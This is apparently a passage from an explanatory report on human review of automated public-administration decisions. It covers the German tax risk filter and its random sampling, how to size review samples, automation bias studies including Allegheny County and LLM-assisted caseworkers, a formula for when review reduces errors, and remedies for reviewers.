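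Under the 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, systems at impact levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement, while a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more detailed requirements, with people carrying out quality assurance at the lower levels and reviewing the system's decisions for accuracy and appropriateness at the higher ones. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its summary, *Progress on AI in government*, mentions stronger testing and monitoring. Human involvement still increases with the impact level.

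The scoring has two weak points. The tool deducts 15% from the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the points on 41 further questions about safeguards. A system with 88 risk points (52%, level III) drops to about 75 points (44%, level II) after the deduction. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department answers the questions itself. The department is also instructed to pick the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer, so a system looks safer when the department can't answer the risk questions.

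A level applies to the whole system, which makes it a crude way to allocate officials' time. If the city's program were rated level III, officials would have to decide all 10,000 cases, and at level II perhaps none. The city could instead treat refusals and grants as separate classes. Reviewing only the 3,000 proposed refusals would take 300 hours and could catch all 60 wrong ones, but the 140 wrong payments would go out unreviewed.

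### How the German tax filter works

Germany has combined a filter with random selection in its tax assessments since January 2017. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, describes the steps for income tax. Software checks each return for signs that the state might lose tax, such as a type of income the taxpayer has never declared or a figure far from last year's. If it finds none, it can issue the assessment without an official reading the return. Otherwise it produces notes on what to check, and the official is generally supposed to deal only with those notes.

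Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code permits fully automated assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case personally. Section 88(5), whose English text is in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*, sets minimum conditions for the filter. Officials must review the returns it flags. They must also be able to select other returns for comprehensive review, and a sufficient number of returns must be randomly selected for them to review. The authorities must regularly check whether the filter is fulfilling its purpose. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* presents the filter as a way to uphold the authorities' duty to investigate the facts when the procedure is fully automated.

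Officials who can pull a case for review can act on information that the software's filter does not cover. For example, an official who hears that a local employer has misreported its staff's wages can call up those employees' tax returns, even though the filter has no rule about that employer. But officials can only use this power when something gives them a reason to, and they have no reason to pull a return that passes straight through the software.

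The law also allows an authority to postpone the full check. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that tax offices may consider cost-effectiveness when they decide how far to investigate. If an office cannot examine a return in time, it can issue the assessment subject to later review, as it usually does for businesses, and change the amount while the assessment remains open to review. Doing the same with a rent subsidy would be harder on people, since a family that has spent the money on rent may be unable to repay it a year later.

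### What a filter misses

Suppose the city builds a filter that flags 1,000 of its 10,000 applications, and officials find 80 wrong proposals among them. A random selection of 1,000 would contain only about 20, so the filter is worth having. But the city can't infer from those 80 whether the other 9,000 applications contain five errors or 500.

They actually contain 120, because the software is wrong in 200 cases altogether. Some of these may be back-pay cases, since people who forgot the clause when writing the program could easily forget it again when writing the filter. Training a filter on the results of past reviews does not solve the problem, because the filter gets better at finding errors like those officials have already found but has no examples of the others.

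To see what the filter misses, the city has to check some of the applications it did not flag and select them without using the filter's criteria. If it draws 500 of the 9,000 at random, it should find about seven errors. That is 1.4%, which suggests about 126 errors among all the unflagged applications. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 30 to 220, but the city can still conclude that the filter probably misses a lot of errors.

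The random selection in section 88(5) is therefore very important for the regular review that the same section requires. Without random selection, the tax authorities could calculate how often a flag leads to a correction, but they could not tell how many wrong returns pass unflagged.

### How many cases to draw

A small sample is enough to learn whether errors exist. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a randomly chosen one has a 0.98 probability of being correct, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is about 0.98ⁿ. For 149 proposals, this chance is just below 5%. By reviewing that many, which takes about 15 hours, the city has a 95% chance of encountering at least one error.

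If the city finds no errors in the sample, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. There could still be nearly 200 wrong decisions, so an error-free sample of this size is weak evidence that the software works.

Measuring the error rate requires reviewing more files. Suppose the city reviews 500 proposals in 50 hours and finds ten errors, or 2%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.8% and 3.2%. That is 80 to 320 errors across all 10,000 applications. To halve the margin, the city would need to review about 2,000 proposals, which would take 200 hours.

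The precision of a sample depends mainly on the number of files reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the total. German states select 2% of income tax returns at random. In Rhineland-Palatinate, which has more than 1.3 million assessments a year, that is about 26,000 returns. In the city, the same quota would yield 200 files with about four errors. The margin of error would then be nearly as large as the error rate. Small authorities therefore need to review a larger share of their cases than large ones for the same precision.

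A computer should draw the sample from the complete list. Officials who choose the files may take the thin ones, and the first 500 applications of the year may come from unusually well-organised people. If 500 applications arrive each week, the city could draw 25 every week for 20 weeks and review them before it adopts the measures. Officials can then correct errors while the measures are still drafts, and the city can find problems before the 20 weeks end.

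### Sampling by group

An average error rate of 2% can hide a group for whom the software works badly. Suppose 300 applicants received a payment on top of their regular wages, and all of the 60 people wrongly refused over back pay are among them. The error rate in this group is 20%. A random sample of 500 will contain about 15 people from this group and three of the back-pay errors, alongside about seven wrong grants. Three errors among ten do not look like a pattern, and about one sample in five will contain no more than one back-pay error.

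The city can check a larger share of files from the groups where it suspects more errors. If it checks 100 files from these 300 applicants and 400 from the remaining 9,700, it should find about 20 errors in the first group and six in the second. The difference between error rates of 20% and 1.5% is hard to overlook, and the work still takes 50 hours.

The city has to scale up the results for each group separately. Twenty per cent of 300 is 60 errors, and 1.5% of 9,700 is about 146, which makes about 206 errors, or 2.1% of all applications. Simply adding the results together would give 26 errors in 500 files, a misleading 5.2%.

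Sampling by group requires somebody to guess which groups matter. People would treat extra payments as a separate category only if they already suspected that the software handles them badly. Sensible starting points are applicants close to the income limit, applicants with unusual kinds of income, large households, and groups that discrimination law protects.

With rule-based software, a single error can also reveal the pattern. A plain random sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60 back-pay cases, and one is enough to expose the missing clause if the reviewer asks why the program counted the €2,400. So reviewers should record the cause of each error as well as count it. With a learned model, a single error seldom has such a clear cause, so the city has to rely more on comparing rates.

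### What officials did with the random cases

All these calculations assume that reviewers find the errors in the files they open. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz tested this for the German tax sample in its audit of 1,164 assessments at four tax offices, including 488 that the random selection had sent for comprehensive review. It found defects in how officials had handled 293 of the 488, or 60%. The offices had set the tax on these returns too low by a net €175,000.

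The 60% also includes cases in which officials had failed to clarify the facts sufficiently, whatever the right tax would have been, so it does not mean that the filter, or even the final tax, was wrong in most cases. The auditors found that officials had checked the random cases no more thoroughly than the flagged ones. Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and they skipped simple checks, such as the distance between home and work, even when a taxpayer's figures looked doubtful.

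If officials check only what the filter has flagged in the randomly sampled files, the sample won't reveal the errors the filter missed. Suppose ten of the city's 500 sampled files contain errors, but reviewers check only the points the software highlights and find three. The city would then report an error rate of 0.6% rather than 2% and conclude that its filter misses very little. In Germany, national working groups rely mostly on the random cases to evaluate and improve the filter, so careless reviews in one state can affect the rules for every state.

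The state tax office replied that it had since trained its staff, that most of the audited cases predated the training, and that officials were now changing more of the randomly selected returns. It also agreed to review its instructions. The auditors wanted these to require full documentation, to stop officials from ignoring discrepancies below a minimum amount, and to state that "credible and plausible" is not a sufficient standard. They also wanted section heads to countersign the randomly selected cases, but the tax office rejected this because it did not fit a signature scheme that the federal and state governments were developing.

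Bavaria had similar difficulties. In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), the state's audit office (ORH) still called for clearly better handling of random cases. The finance ministry had decided against special quality teams, arguing that no evidence from across the states showed they helped. The auditors answered that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so nobody could expect evidence from across the states. Bavaria could have produced its own evidence by sending random cases to a quality team in half of its tax offices and comparing the results.

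### Deciding some cases without the machine

Reviewers cannot copy the software's result if they have not seen it. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) builds on this with a method called prospective benchmarking. When an agency introduces an AI tool, it reserves a random set of cases for officials to decide without the tool. The agency then compares these decisions with those made with it, to see whether the tool improves accuracy, saves time or introduces bias.

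One of their examples is Insight, a system at the US Social Security Administration that flags errors in draft decisions on disability benefits. The agency could evaluate it by switching it off for a random set of cases. They contrast this with the agency's evaluation of another innovation, which grouped similar cases together. The agency compared offices that had volunteered to use the grouping with offices that had refused. The volunteers may have had keener managers, so any improvement might not have come from the grouping.

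In the invented city, officials would decide perhaps 200 randomly chosen applications from the documents alone, at 40 minutes each, without seeing the program's results for the same applications. An official who starts from the pay slips is much more likely to get €16,500 than one who first sees €18,900 on the screen. The program would get about four applications wrong. If the officials got six others wrong, there would be ten disagreements, and a small team could check each one against the regulation.

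This takes 133 hours. In the same time, officials could review more than 1,300 proposals in the ordinary way, and those proposals would contain about 27 errors. The set of 200 also has about a 30% chance of containing no back-pay case. Ordinary sampling is therefore a better use of time for finding errors, as long as reviewers are alert. Benchmarking is more useful for checking whether reviewers are alert. If a second group of officials reviews the same 200 applications with the program's results in front of them and misses errors that the first group avoided, the city knows that its ordinary sample understates the error rate.

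Engstrom and Ho see other benefits. Fresh human decisions provide data for updating a learned model. If a contractor keeps the technical details of its system secret, the human decisions provide a standard that the system must meet. The agency also keeps staff who can do the work, whom the city would need if it had to pause the program.

They also acknowledge weaknesses. Officials who have worked with a tool for years may look only for the kinds of error it flags, even when it is switched off, so the agreement between human and machine would be misleadingly high. They suggest including reviewers who had long experience of the work before the tool was introduced. Reviewers may also have an interest in the result. Those who fear for their jobs might search unusually hard for errors that the machine cannot detect, and those who like the tool might try to make it look good. Working in teams makes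 it harder for reviewers to skew the result. The objection that a good tool should handle every case is strongest when the agency has already validated the tool thoroughly, which few agencies have done.

### A quality review that changed little

Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will adopt benchmarking voluntarily, because an agency has more reason to advertise a tool's successes than to look for its failures. In support, they cite Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus's 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits.

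The study examined decisions made by people, not software. Between 2003 and 2016, the board randomly selected some of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Staff lawyers read these drafts and reported legal errors so that the judge could correct them before issuing the decision. Because the selection was random, the researchers could compare what later happened to reviewed and unreviewed decisions. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the higher court should have overturned fewer of them.

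The review made no appreciable difference to either. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the review's two purposes. It was meant to correct errors, but it also supplied the board's official accuracy figure, and every additional error the lawyers reported would have lowered that figure.

The city could easily create the same conflict. If the head of the benefits office has promised the council an error rate below 1%, and the reviewers report to that person, the sample will tend to show a rate below 1%. It would be safer for the reviewers to report to someone else, such as the city's internal auditors. The city can also compare their findings with an outside measure. If the reviewers find almost no wrong refusals in the sample but courts keep annulling refusals, the reviewers are probably applying too lenient a standard.

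### When officials disagree with each other

Benchmarking compares the software's proposals with human decisions, which vary from one official to another. With the hardship fund, for example, the city may choose which families to help. Two officials who independently decide the same 100 files might differ in 12 of them. If the software's proposals differ from the first official's decisions in 13, the software is about as close to that official as a colleague is, so the 13 differences alone don't show a fault in the software.

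The city should have two officials separately decide at least some of the same files, and it should measure how often they disagree before it judges the program. Where the law leaves only one right answer, as with the rent subsidy, the officials can then settle each difference by checking the regulation and the documents. Engstrom and Ho think team reviews can set the standard for how officials should handle such cases.

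A discretionary decision may have no single right answer, but the city can still look at which cases the disagreements concern. If the two officials differ on all sorts of families, but nearly all of the program's 13 differences concern families with a seriously ill member, the program probably gives illness a different weight than people do. The council can then decide whether it wants that. If the officials themselves disagree in 40 of 100 files, the city can learn very little about the program from the comparison, and it first needs to agree on what counts as serious difficulty.

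Close agreement doesn't prove quality either. A model trained on the city's old decisions will reproduce the officials' shared mistakes, and the benchmark will score each one as correct.

### Fairness to the people selected

A review can take time and cause trouble for the person concerned. A family in the sample may have to find an old pay slip and wait two weeks longer than its neighbours. Random selection at least gives everyone with a similar case the same chance of being reviewed, and nobody has to treat a review as a sign of suspicion. It also has a deterrent effect, because even a taxpayer who knows how to avoid the filter cannot rule out a full check. The tax office in Rhineland-Palatinate names deterrence as one of the purposes of random selection.

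With a filter, by contrast, officials keep checking the same kinds of people. If it flags large families, officials will find more errors among them, partly because they hardly look at anyone else's files. The figures then seem to justify the filter. Officials can also use the random sample to test this, because it gives large families and others an equal chance of review. If errors are no more common among large families in that sample, the city should remove the criterion.

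The city can reduce the burden on the people it selects by handling their files first, so that they do not wait longer than everyone else, and by asking for new documents only when the existing ones leave real doubt. Families in the benchmarking group have a particularly good claim to go first, because they lose the speed of the software without having chosen to.

The people left out of the sample may have more to complain about. A plain sample of 500 includes only about three of the 60 families wrongly refused over back pay. To be fair to the other 57, the city must also search for their cases, including those it has already decided.

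## Whether officials notice wrong results

Output verification protects applicants only if officials can recognize a wrong result. Courts and legislators have mostly assumed that they can, and the Austrian court that cleared the job-chance score did so despite expert reports to the contrary. Research findings are mixed, and much seems to depend on what officials can see besides the output.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

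*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An official commits an error of commission by signing the refusal based on €18,900 even though the pay slip is in the file, and an error of omission by overlooking a doubtful tax return because the software did not flag it.

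*Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits one's prejudice. Suppose an official accepts 80% of the software's wrong refusals, whoever the applicant is, which looks like automation bias. A colleague accepts 95% of the wrong refusals of applicants with foreign names and 65% of the others. If both groups receive the same number of wrong refusals, the colleague's average is also 80%, so the city can see the difference only by counting the groups separately. The two tendencies also call for different remedies. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the software may help the first official, but it gives the colleague more room to choose whose refusals to question.

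People can also distrust software too much, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. This often happens after they see a program make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, as in cockpits and hospitals, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion has mostly been found in studies of prediction, such as which students will do well. An official checking a household's income is diagnosing, and an official looking at a fraud score is closer to predicting, so the same person might trust one program too much and the other too little. The OECD warns in a report on behavioural public administration that civil servants who use AI may develop both automation bias and selective adherence.

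### Experiments before 2025

Researchers in the Netherlands tested both tendencies with predictions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher, and believed that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the researchers therefore reported no evidence of automation bias. In a second study, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a person or a machine. A third study repeated the design with civil servants, shortly after the Dutch child benefits affair, and found no such selective adherence.

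The first result shows only that people did not defer to the machine more than to an expert. Someone who defers to any authoritative advice would produce the same result and still sign an incorrect refusal. The civil servants' result may be partly due to the scandal, which had just made discrimination by algorithm front-page news.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. One group of professionals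 decided without AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the two groups with AI whether relying on theirs could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those who decided alone tended to prefer women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who used the generic AI. The warning evidently did not stop the generic AI from influencing them.

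Yet they did not follow either system very closely. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would mostly have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This is worrying for a public authority because officials can reject a system's advice nearly half the time and still pass on its bias, and even a small bias adds up over thousands of decisions.

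The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of candidate they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. But their analysis also shows that personal preferences had as much influence on people who used no AI, so the software neither removed nor amplified the participants' prejudices.

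EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the results, and the second holds for the fair AI, since bias by nationality persisted even though the system ignored nationality. With the generic AI, participants often departed from the recommendations, which probably reduced the discrimination. It also matters that the researchers paid participants for picking high performers but not for fairness. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and they asked for better guidance on when to override.

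### A real fault in Allegheny County

It would be unethical to deliberately give false risk scores to staff who decide whether to investigate child abuse. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, such staff were shown false scores because of a software fault, and the county was unusually open about it.

In August 2016 the county began giving the screeners on its child welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A statistical model calculated the score from administrative records, predicting whether a child would be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. The screener then decided whether to investigate. If the placement score was 18 or more, the software marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, although a screener could close it with a supervisor's approval.

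Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model worked with incorrect histories. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

Screeners investigated 66% of the calls that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated calls that should have been mandatory about as often as if the software had labelled them correctly.

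Before the tool was introduced, the officials investigated 58% of the calls that would have counted as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. So they generally took account of the score but departed from it more often when it was wrong, as an authority would hope.

Except among the highest scores, however, screeners did not show the same clear ability to recognise a score that was too high. A miscalculated score also did not necessarily lead to a wrong decision, since the score was only one factor. The best independent check is what happened after the investigations. Among the investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose risk the software had understated, but to only 15% of the others. The screeners therefore seem to have been right to worry about the first group.

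De-Arteaga and colleagues think two features of the office helped. Screeners had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. Somebody hired in 2018 would not have had that experience. It is hard to say whether it helped that the software showed no explanation or inputs. A list of inputs might have exposed the zeros, or screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

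The official in the invented city is in the screeners' position only if the pay slip is within reach.

### Caseworkers, adjudicators and language models

Frontline public staff now use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for using it, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries. The Allegheny results may not apply to generative AI, because a language model produces a fluent argument for its answer rather than a number from 1 to 20.

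The most informative trial so far involved people who help applicants rather than officials who decide. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the American scheme that helps poor households buy food. The researchers took the topics from real agency errors, such as overlooked income. Thirty-one caseworkers had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that between 53% and 100% were right, depending on the group. Because they set the accuracy themselves, their findings do not go out of date when the models improve.

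Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly. Those given the best suggestions, at least 96% of which were correct, scored 76%, a large gain but still about 20 points below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. They rejected many correct suggestions, yet caseworkers also accepted wrong ones. On the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers scored 38%, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points. On the easiest of these questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many people gave up an answer they would probably have found alone. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

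Caseworkers could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, and the quality of the suggestions did not significantly affect how often they agreed. Years of experience helped only slightly.

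The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so an official verifying an output, who has the regulation and the file, should do better. Nearly 37% of the caseworkers also failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions closely. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the analysis because caseworkers have many demands on their attention in real life too. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a report on the same project, describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles in which use of the chatbot tended to decline.

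In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a trial with actual officials, eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. If an employee says she left because the workplace was unsafe and the employer disagrees, the adjudicator must send both of them questions. A language model suggested topics and drafted the questions. The adjudicators worked on past claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared drafts without knowing how each was produced.

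All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality, and drafts took an average of only four seconds less, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two adjudicators who said the tool often gave them new ideas wrote better questions with it, which closed the gap between them and their colleagues. An agency that had relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the tool improved everybody's work. The trial included no deliberately wrong suggestions, so it provides little evidence of whether adjudicators would notice them, although all eight said they needed to edit the drafts. The model is also now old, and it was small because the claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own system.

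Two further experiments, neither involving officials, help explain why people accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical cases with and without a language model. Their accuracy was 70.8% without the model and 82.6% with it. When a physician's unaided answer was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 35% of the time.

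Citations changed these figures a great deal. When the model gave no supporting source, physicians adopted 34% of its correct advice and 8% of its wrong advice, so correct advice was about four times as likely to persuade them. When it gave a source, they adopted 77% of the correct advice and 65% of the wrong advice. The citation made the model more persuasive and took away most of the physicians' ability to tell correct advice from wrong. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, so the citation may not explain the whole change. Still, this complicates the usual advice to make language models cite the file or the statute, which Gosciak and colleagues also suggest. A reference in an asylum summary helps a decision-maker who opens the transcript at that page, but it may be worse than no reference for one who doesn't.

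*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines a division of labour that many authorities would find attractive, in which software settles the cases it is sure of and people take the rest. It looked at 122 test items on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong. A city that sends its doubtful applications to officials should therefore consider carefully whether to show them the program's best guess. But hiding the guess also has a drawback. People given a different kind of help did significantly worse on the items where the model was right, and not significantly better on those where it was wrong.

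### When review reduces errors

All these experiments measure two abilities, catching wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone. Suppose a share *e* of the outputs is wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of these and wrongly reverse a share *f* of the right ones. After the review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add. The invented city has 200 wrong proposals among 10,000, so *e* is 2%. If its officials catch half of them, 100 remain. If they also wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct proposals, they add 98 errors. That leaves 198 wrong decisions, or 1.98%, so 1,000 hours of review have reduced the total by two.

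Review lowers the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The table shows this threshold for different error rates, and the result for reviewers who catch 50% of wrong results and wrongly reverse 1% of correct ones.

| Wrong outputs before review | How many times larger *c* must be than *f* | Wrong decisions after review |
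|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10.8% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 4.92% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.98% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 1.25% |

The same reviewers nearly halve the errors of a bad program but more than double those of a very good one. As software improves, officials have to be more careful about reversing its results, but they also see fewer errors to learn from. This is roughly what happened to the caseworkers with the nearly perfect chatbot.

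The calculation also shows that an override rate is a poor measure of whether officials notice wrong results. In the city, officials reverse 100 wrong proposals and 98 right ones, an override rate of 1.98%. Almost half of these overrides are mistakes, yet a manager who knew that the program is wrong in 2% of cases would think the rate ideal. A rate close to zero does not prove automation bias, because the outputs may be right, and a high rate does not prove vigilance. Allegheny's screeners departed from about a third of the "mandatory" labels, but this figure was informative only once De-Arteaga and colleagues could separate the correct labels from the wrong ones. An authority needs to do the same, using a random sample of files or cases that officials decide without the software.

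A review can be worthwhile even if the total number of errors barely changes, because the formula gives every error the same weight. If the officials look only at the 3,000 proposed refusals, they correct 30 of the 60 wrong ones but mistakenly grant the subsidy to about 29 families who earn too much, so the number of errors falls by about one. However, 30 families who need help with the rent now get it, and the city may well consider that worth 29 undeserved payments and 300 hours of work.

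The formula can also help decide which files officials should review. The earlier filter picked out 1,000 applications with 80 wrong proposals, an error rate of 8%. If the same officials reviewed only these applications, they would correct 40 errors and introduce about nine. They would achieve far more in those 100 hours than by reviewing all 10,000 files in 1,000 hours.

Another option is to have a second official review every reversal before it takes effect. Reviewing 198 reversals at six minutes each would take about 20 hours. If the second official spots 80 of the 98 bad reversals and leaves the good ones alone, the city ends up with 118 wrong decisions instead of 198. The review should not create extra work for the first official, since that would discourage justified reversals too.

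The formula treats each file separately, so it undervalues an official who finds the cause of a wrong result, such as the missing back-pay clause, and gets the program fixed.

### Green's argument against relying on officials

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) draws a more radical conclusion from the research of the time. Green collected 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. For example, a legislator with doubts about a risk score might approve it because an official will have the last word.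 If the score then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that official.

On this view, a useless check is worse than none, because without it somebody might have asked whether the system should exist. Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution, in two stages, rather than banning the software or leaving decisions to it. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must justify this in writing and show that the algorithm suits the decision. If it promises human oversight, it must also give evidence that such oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without that evidence, it may not build the algorithm into the decision process. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and it may start using the system only after public review and approval.

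Allegheny County is the obvious counterexample to the first flaw. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from it that people in the process can guard against a program's mistakes, and they warn against full automation. Green could reply that this is one office, where experienced staff can see the original records, and that the case supports the demand for evidence about each particular arrangement. That seems right, since the county's results are a reason to trust hotline screeners who can open the files but hardly apply to a clerk who has 18 seconds to respond to a red flag.

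A second objection is that Green's test sets a demanding standard for software but none for the procedure the software would replace. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of food stamp refusals are incorrect. An agency with that error rate continues to do harm while it proves that a new system is safe. The agency could meet this objection within Green's scheme by comparing the assisted decisions with its present ones, but the scheme should then require that comparison instead of an absolute standard.

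Gathering this evidence also takes a lot of staff time. The Colorado trial took eight adjudicators and six reviewers away from a backlog, lasted more than five weeks, and still did not establish whether adjudicators catch wrong suggestions. A small town cannot repeat that for every program it buys. It could use another authority's results if the software, the screen and the workload are similar, and run a short test of its own staff.

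One reason Italian courts require an official who can reject the output is that the decision must belong to the body with the legal power to make it. Green's argument also does not undermine this reason, which would hold even if the official's checks did not lower the error rate at all. But this reason does not justify telling the public that those checks keep them safe, and Green's argument on that point is hard to rebut.

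### Remedies for reviewers

Having officials work out a result before they see the program's may help less than expected. Physicians who could solve a case unaided still abandoned the right answer about a third of the time when the model was wrong. For the rent subsidy, officials could write down the household's income from the pay slips before the program shows its figure. This takes a minute or two, far less than deciding the whole application, and checks the number most likely to be wrong.

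Prompts that make people stop and think are cheaper, but their wording matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared two kinds of prompt for people checking an AI's plan and draft for errors. People who got "what if" prompts judged most accurately. Those who got prompts about the plan's assumptions, or both kinds together, did worse than people who got no prompt. The differences may be partly due to chance, and the task was writing, not deciding claims. An authority that adds an "Are you sure?" pop-up should still test it before counting it as a safeguard.

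In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the help users received depended on how much they trusted the assistant, and could include reasons for or against its answer. With 30 people in each group, over-reliance among very trusting users seems to have fallen from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance among distrustful users from 65% to 44%. Reducing both mistakes is attractive because a general warning would probably reduce one and increase the other. But over-reliance at 42% is still high, and an authority would have to keep asking its officials how much they trust the program.

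Planted errors are mainly useful for measuring how often officials notice wrong results. Gosciak and colleagues' experiment relied on them, and an authority can routinely do the same by mixing invented applications with known faults into the queue. If officials catch 20 of 50, their catch rate is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. The second look at reversals supplies the other half of the formula, so the city can calculate whether its review does any good. The invented files must never lead to administrative measures. Planting may also keep officials alert, because someone who meets a real error only once in 50 files can easily stop expecting one, but the size of that effect in benefits work is a guess. The city can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

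The caseworkers' results count against relying on general experience to prepare officials, and the Allegheny screeners' results favour training in which officials decide cases from the original records without a score. New staff could do this for their first weeks, and experienced staff for a day now and then. It would also help to show officials real wrong outputs from their own system and tell them later which of their overrides were right. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they got no such feedback, and without it officials cannot learn when to trust a program.

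Giving each official fewer cases is the most expensive remedy. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complicated tasks increased over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced automation bias. In Colorado, reviewers compared the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the trial questions in 56% of comparisons and the original ones in 26%. This may be because the adjudicators had no backlog to clear during the trial, but they may also have been better than average or have tried harder because someone was watching.

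The city can give its officials more time per file without hiring anyone if they review fewer files. Its 1,000 hours allow six minutes for each of the 10,000 proposals or 20 minutes for each of the 3,000 refusals. Suppose that with 20 minutes officials catch 80% of the wrong refusals and reverse 0.3% of the right ones. They would then correct 48 errors and add about nine, a net gain of 39 instead of two. The city would still need to review a sample of the grants.

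## Review, correction and court control after adoption

Some of the 60 wrong refusals will get past every earlier check. Once the city adopts them as measures, the families lose the subsidy. The applicant with back pay can then ask for an explanation, ask the city to reconsider, or go to court. The city can also correct the refusal on its own initiative.

### Getting an explanation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this information must contain after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied,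 so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

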